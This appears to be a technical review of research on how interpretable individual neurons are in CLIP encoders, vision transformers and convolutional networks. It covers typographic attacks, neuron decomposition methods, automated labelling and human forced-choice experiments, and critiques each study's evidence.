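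Superposition theory predicts that learning from captions makes neurons more polysemantic. The CLIP studies offer only hints about whether it does, because they didn't score an ordinary classifier in the same way. Goh and colleagues say that CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognizes with combinations of neurons rather than a dedicated neuron for each. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognize photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. So CLIP represents more concepts than it has dedicated neurons for, but this could be true of an ImageNet classifier too.

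Individual neurons carry a lot of information. Goh and colleagues trained a classifier that used only three neurons per ImageNet category on average, and the correct category was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. That is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. This result suggests that useful concepts correspond to single neurons to some degree, though a neuron can help identify dogs and still respond to something unrelated.

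### Typographic attacks

If neurons respond to both objects and their names, writing a word on a picture might make CLIP misclassify it. Goh and colleagues tested this by writing the same word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top category to the intended one. Without the added words, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time.

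| Text written on the image | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers chose "trash", "meow" and "$$$" for the attacks by looking for neurons sensitive to particular text. For example, a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. The attacks' success therefore confirms predictions derived from the neurons, which is stronger evidence than a description made after the fact.

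A typographic attack is still a weak test of any single neuron, because writing on an image can change the activations of thousands of neurons, and the attack doesn't show which of them caused the error. Goh and colleagues found "shark" and several other attacks by trying the names of ImageNet categories, without looking at neurons. Raising one neuron's activation directly, as they did for emotions, comes closer to isolating its effect.

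The attacks also work on CLIP's transformers. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words on them and made CLIP choose between the object and the word. The accuracy of OpenAI's RN50 fell from 97.8% with the words covered to 36.6% with them visible, so it usually chose the word. On average, OpenAI's ResNets scored 35.8% and its ViTs 43.6%. Training data made a larger difference, with ViTs of the same design scoring from 68% to 92% depending on the dataset they were trained on.

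A network's vulnerability to written words is weak evidence of whether its neurons are easy to interpret. In ViTs, attention seems to cause much of this vulnerability. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the effect to specialized attention heads in the later layers, and switching them off improves accuracy on attacked images by up to 22% with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes the same problem in CLIP encoders that newer vision-language models use.

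Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the multimodal interpretation in *Language-biased image classification* (2022). They put words on photographs and tested four of CLIP's ResNet encoders (including RN50-x4) and two of its ViTs. People take longer to name a picture when the word on it has a related meaning. If CLIP represented words and pictures in the same way, one might expect related words to change its answers more often than unrelated ones. The study found no such effect in any of the six encoders. Adding the word "animal" or "person" also made all the image vectors more alike, without selectively affecting pictures of animals or people.

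Lemesle and colleagues conclude that CLIP represents written words separately from the things they name. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that multimodal neurons are typical of the encoder, but it doesn't refute individual cases. They compared vectors from the end of the encoder, where many neurons contribute, so a minority of neurons that respond to both words and pictures could be hard to detect.

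### Splitting neurons by attention head

More recently, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) divided the neurons in this layer into smaller parts in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. Their method relies on the attention layer at the end of CLIP's ResNets, which combines the positions in the image into a single vector. The attention layer has several heads, and each head weights the positions separately, so a neuron can affect the output along many paths, one through each head.

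For one neuron and one head, the contribution to the output is

r = (Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ)w

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, aᵢ is the head's weight for that position, and w is a fixed vector for this neuron and head. If the activations at two positions are 4 and 0, and the head gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the contribution is 3w. Another image might produce 0.5w, but the contribution always lies along w. Since w is in the same space as CLIP's caption vectors, Bu and Gandelsman can describe it with the words whose vectors best reconstruct it.

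They tested the method on RN50x16, a larger model than the one Goh and colleagues focused on. Replacing each neuron-head contribution with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, but the formula more or less guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that each neuron-head pair has a single meaning. The result for whole neurons is more informative. Each head has its own w, so a neuron's total contribution can point in different directions for different images. Allowing each neuron only one direction reduced accuracy to 66.9%, and allowing four raised it to 70.0%.

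Some of these paths correspond to narrower concepts. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its path through head 21 contributes most for butterfly patterns on clothing. Bu and Gandelsman selected this pair because it was the closest match to the word "butterfly", so it is another hand-picked example. But they also found several such subdivisions in each of six other neurons, drawn at random from 30 that matched English words well.

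Even so, they report that neuron-head pairs remain polysemantic. The butterfly pair and a pair that mostly responds to internet routers each have an unrelated image among their top ten. They also measured how tightly each component's top ten images cluster, and found far more pairs than neurons with tightly clustered images. But there are 48 heads, and so 48 times as many pairs as neurons, which means that more pairs would have tightly clustered images even if the proportion were the same for both.

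The method covers only the last layer, and Bu and Gandelsman don't estimate what share of neurons or pairs is polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons also occur in CLIP's ViT encoders. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* describes neurons in these encoders that correspond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

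## Case studies of neurons in vision transformers

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used feature visualization to find out what ViT neurons respond to. They worked mainly with ViT-B/16, which has 12 transformer blocks and cuts images into patches of 16×16 pixels. They also tried the method on many other designs, for 38 models in total.

### Synthetic images for transformer neurons

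ViT-B/16 represents each patch with 768 numbers, except in the hidden layer of each MLP, where it uses 3,072. Ghiasi and colleagues visualized one coordinate at a time, adding up its activation over all the patches. Starting from random noise x, they adjusted the pixels over 400 steps to increase

Σₖ [Σₚ fₚ(aₖ(x)) − λTV(aₖ(x))]

Here fₚ is the coordinate's activation at patch p, and aₖ(x) is one of eight altered copies of the image, each with a random shift, a colour change and added noise. A pattern that still activates the coordinate after these changes is less likely to depend on a few exact pixel values. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it with a small weight λ discourages speckled images.

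The method produced readable images for hidden MLP neurons, taken after the GELU. For the keys, queries and values of the attention layers, it mostly produced fine-grained noise that looked much the same in early and late layers. (An attention layer compares the query from one position with the keys from all positions to set how much of each position's value to take.) For the vectors that enter the attention layers, the images were roughly meaningful in early blocks but not in deeper ones.

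Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to width. They suggest that a ViT has to pack too many concepts into 768 numbers, while the 3,072 hidden neurons leave room to keep concepts apart. This fits superposition theory, but hidden neurons also form a privileged basis, which the coordinates of keys, queries and values don't. Rotating a head's queries and keys together doesn't change its attention, because attention depends only on their dot products. These coordinates would therefore probably be hard to interpret at any width.

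Ghiasi and colleagues showed each synthetic image next to the ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most, with a map of the neuron's activation at each patch. For one neuron in layer 5, the synthetic image looks like gravel. The top photograph shows a lizard on a gravel road, and the neuron is active on the gravel but not on the lizard. A neuron in layer 6 responds to grass and snow behind a wolf.

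From early to late layers, the neurons progress from edges and textures through patterns and parts to whole objects, much as channels do in a convolutional network. Their activations also stay local until the last block, even though attention lets every patch affect every other from the first block. The last block spreads information evenly across the patches. After it, applying the classifier to a single patch instead of the class token still gives 75.75% accuracy on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token.

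Locality is one possible benefit of convolution, but a ViT evidently learns fairly local responses anyway. This may be because each patch starts as a small square of the image and the residual stream carries its content forward.

### An objection to the method

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, declined to use this procedure because one of its steps "seems hard to justify". They add that there is no generally accepted way to make such images for ViTs. They did follow Ghiasi and colleagues in taking ViT units only from the MLP layers.

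The objection applies to the synthetic images, not the photographs. Anyone can find the photographs that most activate the gravel neuron without generating images, so the individual examples are mostly unaffected. The contrast between MLP neurons and the parts of attention is more vulnerable because it relies heavily on which synthetic images looked readable. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) offers some support from a different procedure, reporting informative synthetic images for both convolutional networks and ViTs.

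### Abstract concepts in CLIP's transformers

Ghiasi and colleagues also compared ViTs trained as classifiers with ViTs trained by CLIP. In the classifiers, neurons in deep layers detect single objects or common backgrounds. In a CLIP model, the synthetic image for one unit in layer 10 appears to show skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The synthetic image for another unit resembles a disco ball, and its photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer. Ghiasi and colleagues interpret the first as a unit for morbidity and the second as a unit for music.

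The music unit is convincing because a record player and a performer look very different. However, the published figures show only seven of the ten most activating images for each unit, so up to three may not fit. They also don't show whether the music unit responds to the written word "music", as the Spider-Man neuron does to "spider".

Some of the other interpretations are less well supported. A unit in layer 5 responds to images made of several pictures side by side, and Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that it may detect captions such as "before and after" or "step-by-step". But it could instead detect the sharp straight boundary between two pictures. Similar units respond to scenes from above and to many copies of the same object.

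Together with the work on CLIP's ResNets, these examples suggest that how abstract a neuron's concept is depends more on training than on architecture. CLIP training produces neurons for broad topics in both ResNets and ViTs, while ordinary classifiers of either architecture have neurons for objects and their parts. The comparison is informal, since nobody counted the neurons. It also doesn't show that a neuron for music responds to a single concept any more consistently than one for dog snouts.

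### Word labels for MLP outputs

Inspecting images by hand is too slow for thousands of units, so *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP-Dissect to label units automatically. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each of 113,305 images. For each unit, CLIP-Dissect then picks the word whose scores best fit the images that activate the unit most, and gives a similarity score for the fit.

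The labelled units came from four ViTs, each with 12 blocks. One was trained on ImageNet labels, one was a CLIP encoder, and the other two, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder (MAE), were trained on images without labels. The units were the 768 outputs of each MLP layer, 9,216 per model. These outputs are sums that the layer adds to the residual stream, not hidden neurons, so they have no privileged basis.

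In every model, colours are the most common category of label in the first layer. Textures and materials are most prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals dominate the late ones. Labels in the first layer often repeat, with 19 units labelled "green" in the ImageNet model, and late layers have about twice as many different labels as the first. The progression is very similar in a ResNet-50, which fits what Ghiasi and colleagues saw in their synthetic images.

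Training also affects the labels. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled units correspond to activities such as golf or cooking, which captions often mention. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained the networks further on images of birds or blood cells, the late layers became somewhat less varied and their labels shifted towards the new task.

This study is a poor basis for estimating the share of interpretable units, because Dorszewski and colleagues counted a label as reliable if its score was above the average for its own layer. Roughly half the units in almost any layer will meet that criterion. On average, 309 to 331 of the 768 units per layer (40% to 43%) met it, as did 893 of 2,048 channels (44%) in the last layer they examined in the ResNet-50. The researchers acknowledge that the criterion hides differences between models.

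The average similarity scores, which are more informative, were about 0.21 for the ResNet-50 and DINOv2, and 0.17 for the other three ViTs. This small gap is weak evidence that convolution helps, because DINOv2 matches the ResNet without it. The comparison is also unfair to the ViTs, because only the ResNet's units have a privileged basis.

The labels may also miss what neurons in early layers respond to, since CLIP matches words to whole images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features in early layers often respond to only a few patches, so the whole image reveals little about them.

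### Mixed units and superposition

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for mixed units directly. They recorded the 1,024 MLP outputs in each of the 24 blocks of CLIP's ViT-L/14, which makes 24,576 units. As test images, they drew 500 simple pictures of one to five shapes, with five kinds of shape, six colours and five positions. For each unit, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of these 16 features appeared. They then calculated the entropy of the counts,

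−Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

where aᵢ is feature i's share of the total. Low entropy means that a few features dominate, and the researchers treated units with the lowest entropy as the most selective.

Many of these selective units responded to more than one feature. Unit 563 in block 16 responded most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink, and unit 466 in block 18 to pink and black shapes. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues conclude that this proves superposition.

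Selecting the units with the lowest entropy makes this result hard to interpret. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so a unit that responds to anything red still has counts spread over all the shapes and positions. If each picture shows one object, that unit's entropy is about 2.2 (using natural logarithms), while a unit that responds only to red squares has an entropy of about 1.6. The selection therefore favours units that respond to combinations of features. Since MLP outputs have no privileged basis, mixed units would be unsurprising even in a network without superposition.

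They also tested whether features that share units are harder for CLIP to tell apart. For each pair of features, they added each unit's shares for the two features, then summed over the 1,000 lowest-entropy units. Pairs with high totals had image vectors that were closer together and easier to confuse, although the researchers call the correlation weak.

But the total measures how much the selected units respond to either feature, not whether the same units respond to both. If one unit responds only to red and another only to squares, the total for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. The total is also 2 if both units respond half to red and half to squares. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about superposition.

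### Neurons that affect the classification

Another approach is to examine how a neuron affects the network's answer. When a hidden MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector w, its output weights, to the residual stream. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) compared these vectors with the ones the classifier uses to recognize each category. If the rows of a matrix E are the category vectors, the entries of Ew score how much the neuron pushes towards each category.

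Researchers examined seven ViTs, including ViT-B/32, which has 3,072 hidden neurons in each of its 12 blocks. For every category, they found the neuron in each layer whose output weights matched it best. In the deeper layers, these matches were significantly closer than in a network with random weights. In the MLP layers, they were closest shortly before the end of the network. One model was an exception, perhaps because it averages all the patches instead of using a class token.

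The neurons also seem to matter when the network classifies real images. Vilas and colleagues checked how often the five most active neurons at a position included one that pushed towards the correct category. In the MLP layers near the end, this happened more often for images that the network classified correctly, with the same exception.

This shows that many categories have a neuron devoted to promoting them, at least roughly. It doesn't show that most neurons promote a single category, because taking the best match for each category ignores all the other neurons. Vilas and colleagues also didn't establish what activates these neurons. A neuron that promotes "zebra" might respond to stripes, to savannah or to several unrelated things.

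Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, tested influence by changing the neurons. Their method, NeuronPath, picks one hidden neuron per layer for each image. It scores a set of neurons w₁, …, w_N by gradually raising them from zero to their actual values and tracking how the probability F of the correct category responds:

score = Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂F(αw₁, …, αw_N)/∂wₗ dα

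Wang and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. The method starts at the first layer and keeps the neuron that raises the score most, then does the same at each later layer. They then set the chosen neurons to zero or doubled them, and compared the results with those from removing the most active neuron in each layer. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy in percentage points.

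| Network | Neurons changed | Chosen neurons removed | Chosen neurons doubled | Most active neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 of 36,864 | −2.40 | +2.04 | +0.07 |
| ViT-B/32 | 12 of 36,864 | −3.81 | +3.06 | −0.15 |
| ViT-L/32 | 24 of 98,304 | −5.28 | +5.02 | +0.16 |
| MAE-B/16 | 12 of 36,864 | −26.50 | +7.28 | −2.80 |

These are large effects for so few neurons, especially in the masked autoencoder. But the score uses the correct category, so it selects neurons that push towards the right answer, and doubling them should help. The last column shows that the most active neurons in a layer hardly affect the answer in the three ordinary ViTs, so a high activation doesn't imply that a neuron matters.

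Wang and colleagues also found that images of the same category tend to share influential neurons, and that similar categories use similar neurons. This is some evidence that the neurons have consistent roles. But the researchers measured success by changes in the network's output, without having to interpret any of the neurons. A neuron can change the output even if it responds to many unrelated things.

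### From a neuron to a direction that text can describe

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* uses caption vectors to describe a neuron's effect in words, as does Bu and Gandelsman's work on ResNets. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt applied the method to post-GELU hidden neurons in CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

A neuron with activation pᵢ at position i adds pᵢw to the residual stream there, where w is the neuron's output weight vector. CLIP's output depends only on the class token, so what the neuron adds at a patch affects the output only if a later layer moves it to the class token. The neuron also adds to the class token directly, but the direct contributions of CLIP's MLP layers barely change from image to image.

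An attention head in a later layer adds the following to the class token:

Σᵢ aᵢVzᵢ

Here zᵢ is the vector at position i, aᵢ is the weight the head gives that position, and V is a fixed matrix. Part of zᵢ is the neuron's contribution pᵢw. Putting that in place of zᵢ gives the part of the head's output that comes from the neuron:

Σᵢ aᵢV(pᵢw) = (Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ)Vw

Finally, a matrix P converts the class token into CLIP's shared space for images and captions. Adding up every head h in every later layer gives the neuron's second-order effect:

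φ = Σₕ (Σᵢ aᵢʰpᵢ)PVʰw

As in Bu and Gandelsman's formula, each head contributes along its own fixed vector, here PVʰw, and the image determines the proportions. (Layer normalization complicates the formula, and the researchers corrected for it in their experiments.)

If two later heads have vectors u and v, the neuron's effect might be 2u + v on one image and 4u + 2v on another. These effects point in the same direction, but the second is twice as large. On a third image, the effect might be u + 3v, which points in a different direction. The neuron therefore has one consistent direction only if the heads respond to it in similar proportions across images.

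Gandelsman and colleagues found the main direction r of each neuron's largest effects. In layer 9 of ViT-B/32, r accounted for only 48.2% of the variation. But replacing each effect with a multiple of r plus a constant hardly reduced ImageNet accuracy. The effects do matter for accuracy, since replacing them all with their averages reduced it to 29.6%. So r apparently keeps what matters for classification, even though it loses much of the other variation.

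To describe r in words, they approximated it as a weighted sum of caption vectors:

r ≈ Σⱼ γⱼtⱼ

Each tⱼ is the vector of a word or phrase, and an algorithm chooses a few of these vectors from a large pool. The pools included the 30,000 most common English words and about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. The result for each neuron is a list of phrases with positive or negative weights.

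Some lists are fairly coherent. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the top words are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all suggest winter. For neuron 2914, the top words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the top image descriptions include a stretch limousine and a Bullmastiff's neck folds. The images on which this neuron has the largest effect include cars and boats.

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that neurons often combine unrelated concepts, but they don't report how often. They needed about 128 phrases per neuron to approach the original accuracy, but that doesn't show how many neurons combine concepts, because a neuron for one clear concept might also need many phrases if no single phrase had exactly the right vector. Whether a neuron for both yachts and cabriolets combines unrelated concepts also depends on how broad a concept may be, since both are expensive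 vehicles.

Better evidence comes from using the lists to fool CLIP. The researchers took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best distinguished two categories, found phrases that those neurons associated with the wrong category, and generated pictures that included the phrases. CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures for deer, compared with 0.3 when the researchers used random neurons. For four other pairs of categories, it made the intended mistake on between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures, compared with at most 1.3. Some of the odd associations therefore affect CLIP's answers, but testing 100 neurons at once doesn't show how many of them are mixed.

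The neurons are at least selective, since each has a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. Their activations also show roughly where objects are in an image. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a category name, then used the result to separate objects from backgrounds. This classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, slightly better than the best earlier method they tested. But selective neurons can still have more than one meaning, as with a neuron that responds only to yachts and cabriolets.

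### Existence and frequency

A few good examples are enough to rule out the strongest version of the convolution explanation, in which a network without convolution has no interpretable neurons at all. The gravel neuron is one such example, since its synthetic image, top photograph and activation map are consistent with one another. The evidence is still weaker than for InceptionV1's curve detectors, because none of these studies worked out how a ViT neuron computes its response or rebuilt one by hand.

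Convolution might still make neurons with a single clear meaning much more common. To find out, researchers would have to choose a ViT's hidden neurons at random and judge them by the same standard as a convolutional network's channels. Zimmermann and colleagues came closer by drawing 84 units at random from each of nine networks, including ViTs. With real photographs as references, people chose the right image about 80% of the time for every network. But this is an average score on a task, and the share of ViT neurons with a single clear meaning remains unknown.

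## Experiments with human judges

One way to compare neurons across very different networks is to test how well people can predict what activates them. In the forced-choice task, a person sees images that activate a unit and then picks which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing scores 50%. The same task works for a channel in a convolutional network and a neuron in a ViT because nobody has to name the unit's concept or decide how broad a concept may be.

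### One trial of the task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task for channels inside GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues later adapted it for other networks.

Suppose the unit responds to dog snouts. On the right of the screen, the participant sees nine photographs that strongly activate the unit, mostly of dogs. On the left are nine photographs with the lowest, often negative, activations, perhaps of bridges and office buildings. Two new photographs, called the queries, appear in the middle, one with a strong activation and one with a very low activation. The participant picks the query that fits the right-hand set, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then finds out whether the answer was correct.

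The researchers chose these images by ranking ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs by how strongly each one activated the unit. The top 180 served as references and the next 20 as queries, enough for 20 different trials. To make the trials equally informative, the researchers divided the 180 references into nine bands of 20 and took one image from each band for every trial. They chose the low-activation images in the same way from the other end of the ranking.

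The correct answer therefore always ranks between 181st and 200th out of more than a million images. This makes the task as easy as possible and limits the score to the extremes of a unit's behaviour.

A unit can also score high without having a single meaning. InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars would probably score high, because its reference images would show both, and a participant could match a new photograph of a car to the cars. The task measures how predictable a unit's strongest responses are. A unit that responds to many unrelated things should be harder to predict, but one with two or three obvious meanings may not be.

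In the original experiment on GoogLeNet, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Their accuracy was close to chance when they saw only the queries. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts and laypeople did not differ significantly.

Borowski and colleagues also compared channels that earlier researchers had picked for being interpretable with channels drawn at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the worry that published examples from InceptionV1 are unrepresentative, at least for the strongest activations. The evidence is limited because scores were near 92%, which left little room for the hand-picked channels to do better.

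### Nine networks on the same task

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the task on nine networks. Six were convolutional classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool a network). The others were a ViT-B trained as a classifier and two CLIP image encoders, one a ResNet-50 and the other a ViT-B.

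For each network, at least 63 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, completed 40 trials each, and 30 different people judged each unit. The researchers collected 133,310 responses on 767 units, including those from the harder version of the task described below. They kept 76,000 responses after removing those from people who failed attention checks, answered suspiciously quickly or slowly, or took part more than once.

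With photographs as references, every network scored around 80%. GoogLeNet, the oldest, scored highest, ahead of ConvNeXt and the ViT. Few of the differences between networks were statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that none was large enough to matter in practice.

The researchers chose the number of units to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between networks, which they considered practically relevant. In a pilot, two networks had differed by about that much, and scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units per network and the same spread, the difference between two networks' averages has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%, so the 3-point difference could easily be due to which units were sampled.

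ConvNeXt scored below GoogLeNet, as the ViT did, even though ConvNeXt uses convolution. Any drop in interpretability may therefore come from something else the newer networks share, such as their block design or training recipe. But the drop is small, so the evidence is weak.

CLIP's ResNet-50 scored about the same as the ordinary one, even though it learned from about 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's labels. Superposition theory predicts that learning from captions makes neurons more polysemantic. The scores showed little sign of this, but they don't rule it out, because a unit with several obvious meanings can still score well.

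### Which layers the units came from

In most of the convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from the convolution layers, the normalization layers, and the outputs of the residual blocks. They left out the first convolution, and in GoogLeNet they used only the last layers of each block. In the ViTs, they used only the MLP layers ("position-wise feedforward layers"). They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because picking directly from all units would have favoured the wide layers late in convolutional networks.

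"Feedforward layers" could refer to the hidden neurons, the outputs or both. The difference matters because the hidden neurons form a privileged basis and the outputs don't. If many of the ViT's units were outputs, the ViT was at a disadvantage when it came within 3 points of ResNet-50, and a fairer comparison might have put it ahead. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, which replaces the participants with an automated score (the MIS), describes the same study's ViT units differently, as coming from "the linear layers in each attention head".

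ConvNeXt's average has a similar problem because it includes units from normalization layers and block outputs as well as the hidden neurons most comparable to a ViT's.

Scores varied little with layer position in most networks, including the ViT trained on ImageNet, so they showed no sign of the difficulty in early layers that the locality explanation predicts. However, the experiment covered only 84 of the ViT's units, about seven for each of its 12 blocks, so it could have missed a moderate deficit in the early layers.

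Position did matter in both CLIP encoders, where later layers scored higher. Here again, a ResNet and a ViT with the same kind of training resemble each other. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones.

The researchers also tested whether units within convolutional networks are easier to understand if their activation is concentrated in one part of the image, or if they respond to few images. Neither property correlated strongly with the score. For concentration, the rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Local responses therefore did not reliably make these channels easier to interpret, which is weak evidence against locality as the explanation for the reported gap.

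### Less extreme images

Zimmermann and colleagues then made the queries less extreme while keeping the same references. They took the positive query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, instead of from just below the top 180 images, and moved the negative query in from the other end to match. At the 99th percentile, roughly 12,800 training images activate the unit more strongly than the query.

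Scores with photographs fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Most units became harder to predict, but by very different amounts. Units that were easy at first did not necessarily stay easy. People who had learned what a unit's top images have in common often could not tell which of two more typical images activated it more strongly.

One explanation is that units have other meanings that appear only at moderate activations, as with CLIP's region neuron. But a unit with one clear meaning would also be harder to predict at those activations. A dog-snout detector might respond moderately to a small, blurred dog in the background, and a participant could easily miss the dog or think a bear in the other photograph was a better match.

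The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair, since the references and queries might come from separate groups of images that activate a unit for different reasons. They looked at the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found distributions with a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. They took this as a sign that the queries should involve the same behaviour as the references. This evidence is weak, because two unrelated features with overlapping ranges of activation can also produce a single peak.

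The harder queries were tested only on ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50, so nobody knows whether a ViT's score would fall further. This is a serious gap in the comparison because two networks could look similar on their top 200 images but differ greatly on the other million.

### Scores without useful references

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can solve a trial by elimination. In one of their examples, the images with the lowest activations show corn. It is hard to say what the images with the highest activations have in common, but if one of the two query images shows corn, the participant can choose the other without understanding what activates the unit.

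A control experiment measured how much the low-activation references help, using two of the networks from 2023, ResNet-50 and the ViT classifier (a ViT-B/32). It kept those references but replaced the nine high-activation ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These replacements give almost no information about what the unit detects, so participants who relied only on them should have scored 50%.

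The judges scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), in 2,480 trials with 62 people, and 53.6% on the ViT (51.3% to 55.9%), in 1,840 trials with 46 people. Both scores are above chance, and the margin is clearly larger for ResNet-50. There was a hint of this in the GoogLeNet experiments, where showing low-activation images alongside high-activation ones tended to improve scores.

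Colin and colleagues subtracted these baselines from the scores in the 2023 study. ResNet-50 then scored 23.0 points above its baseline and the ViT 26.4 points above its own (they round this to 27), which reversed the ranking.

Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, because a network with a higher baseline also has less room to improve on it. Suppose a participant understands a unit well enough to be certain of the answer in a fraction k of trials, and otherwise does as well as people did in the control experiment. With a baseline of b, the expected score is

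s = k + (1 − k)b

Solving for k gives the share of the room above the baseline that participants gained:

k = (s − b)/(1 − b)

For ResNet-50, this is (0.83 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.575. For the ViT, it is (0.80 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536) = 0.569.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
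| Share of the room above the baseline | 0.575 | 0.569 |

ResNet-50 is 3 points ahead on the original scores, the ViT is 3.4 points ahead after subtraction, and the two are almost equal as shares of the available room. None of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. If units vary as much as they did in the pilot, the margin of error is about 5 points for the difference after subtraction and about 0.11 for the difference in shares.

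Whether to remove the baseline at all is also debatable. If a unit's lowest activations all come from pictures of corn, then corn probably suppresses the unit, and someone who notices this has learned something true about it. But researchers usually mean something else when they say they know what a neuron detects, and the 2023 study treated its scores as a measure of how well people understand a unit.

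The reason for ResNet-50's higher baseline is unknown. Its low-activation images may have more in common. Many of its units came from layers before the ReLU, where activations can be strongly negative, so each unit may respond negatively to a recognizable kind of image. If the ViT's units came after its GELU, their activations could never fall below about −0.17, and the images with the lowest activations would be less informative.

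For this pair of networks, the forced-choice task provides no good evidence that convolution makes units easier to interpret. Architecture could still have an effect of several points in either direction. Nobody has measured GoogLeNet's baseline, so a similar correction might shrink or increase its lead over the ViT. Colin and colleagues abandoned forced choice for the rest of their work and asked people to locate or describe features from six ViTs.

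We also can't determine from these results how much of the original gap architecture explains, because that would require a language model's score on a comparable task. But they weaken the claim that removing convolution turns mostly predictable units into mostly unpredictable ones, at least for the strongest activations.

### The MACO study

One experiment with human judges found a clear disadvantage for a ViT. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, a method for making synthetic images, and tested whether the images helped people predict a network's responses.

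An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Older methods of feature visualization adjust both. In modern networks, this tends to produce far more fine-grained detail than natural images have. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over natural photographs and adjusts only the phases φ, so the image is always

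x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ adds the waves back together. As in ordinary feature visualization, the method works step by step to increase the unit's activation, with random crops and added noise along the way.

Fel and colleagues' experiment used VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Each trial showed two copies of the same photograph, with a grey square covering a different part of each. One square covered the part whose removal reduced the unit's activation most. The other covered a different object or another part of the same object. Participants had to pick the copy that produced the higher activation. The researchers analysed data from 174 people, each randomly assigned to see MACO images with a mask that hides unimportant areas, MACO images without the mask, images from an older method, or no reference images.

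MACO images helped significantly compared with no references, and the older images did not. Across all four groups, the ViT was harder to predict than either convolutional network. The log-odds of a correct answer were 0.49 lower for the ViT than for ResNet50, and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. If people were right 70% of the time for ResNet50, a difference of 0.49 would put them at about 59% for the ViT. Both differences were highly significant, but the difference between the two convolutional networks was not.

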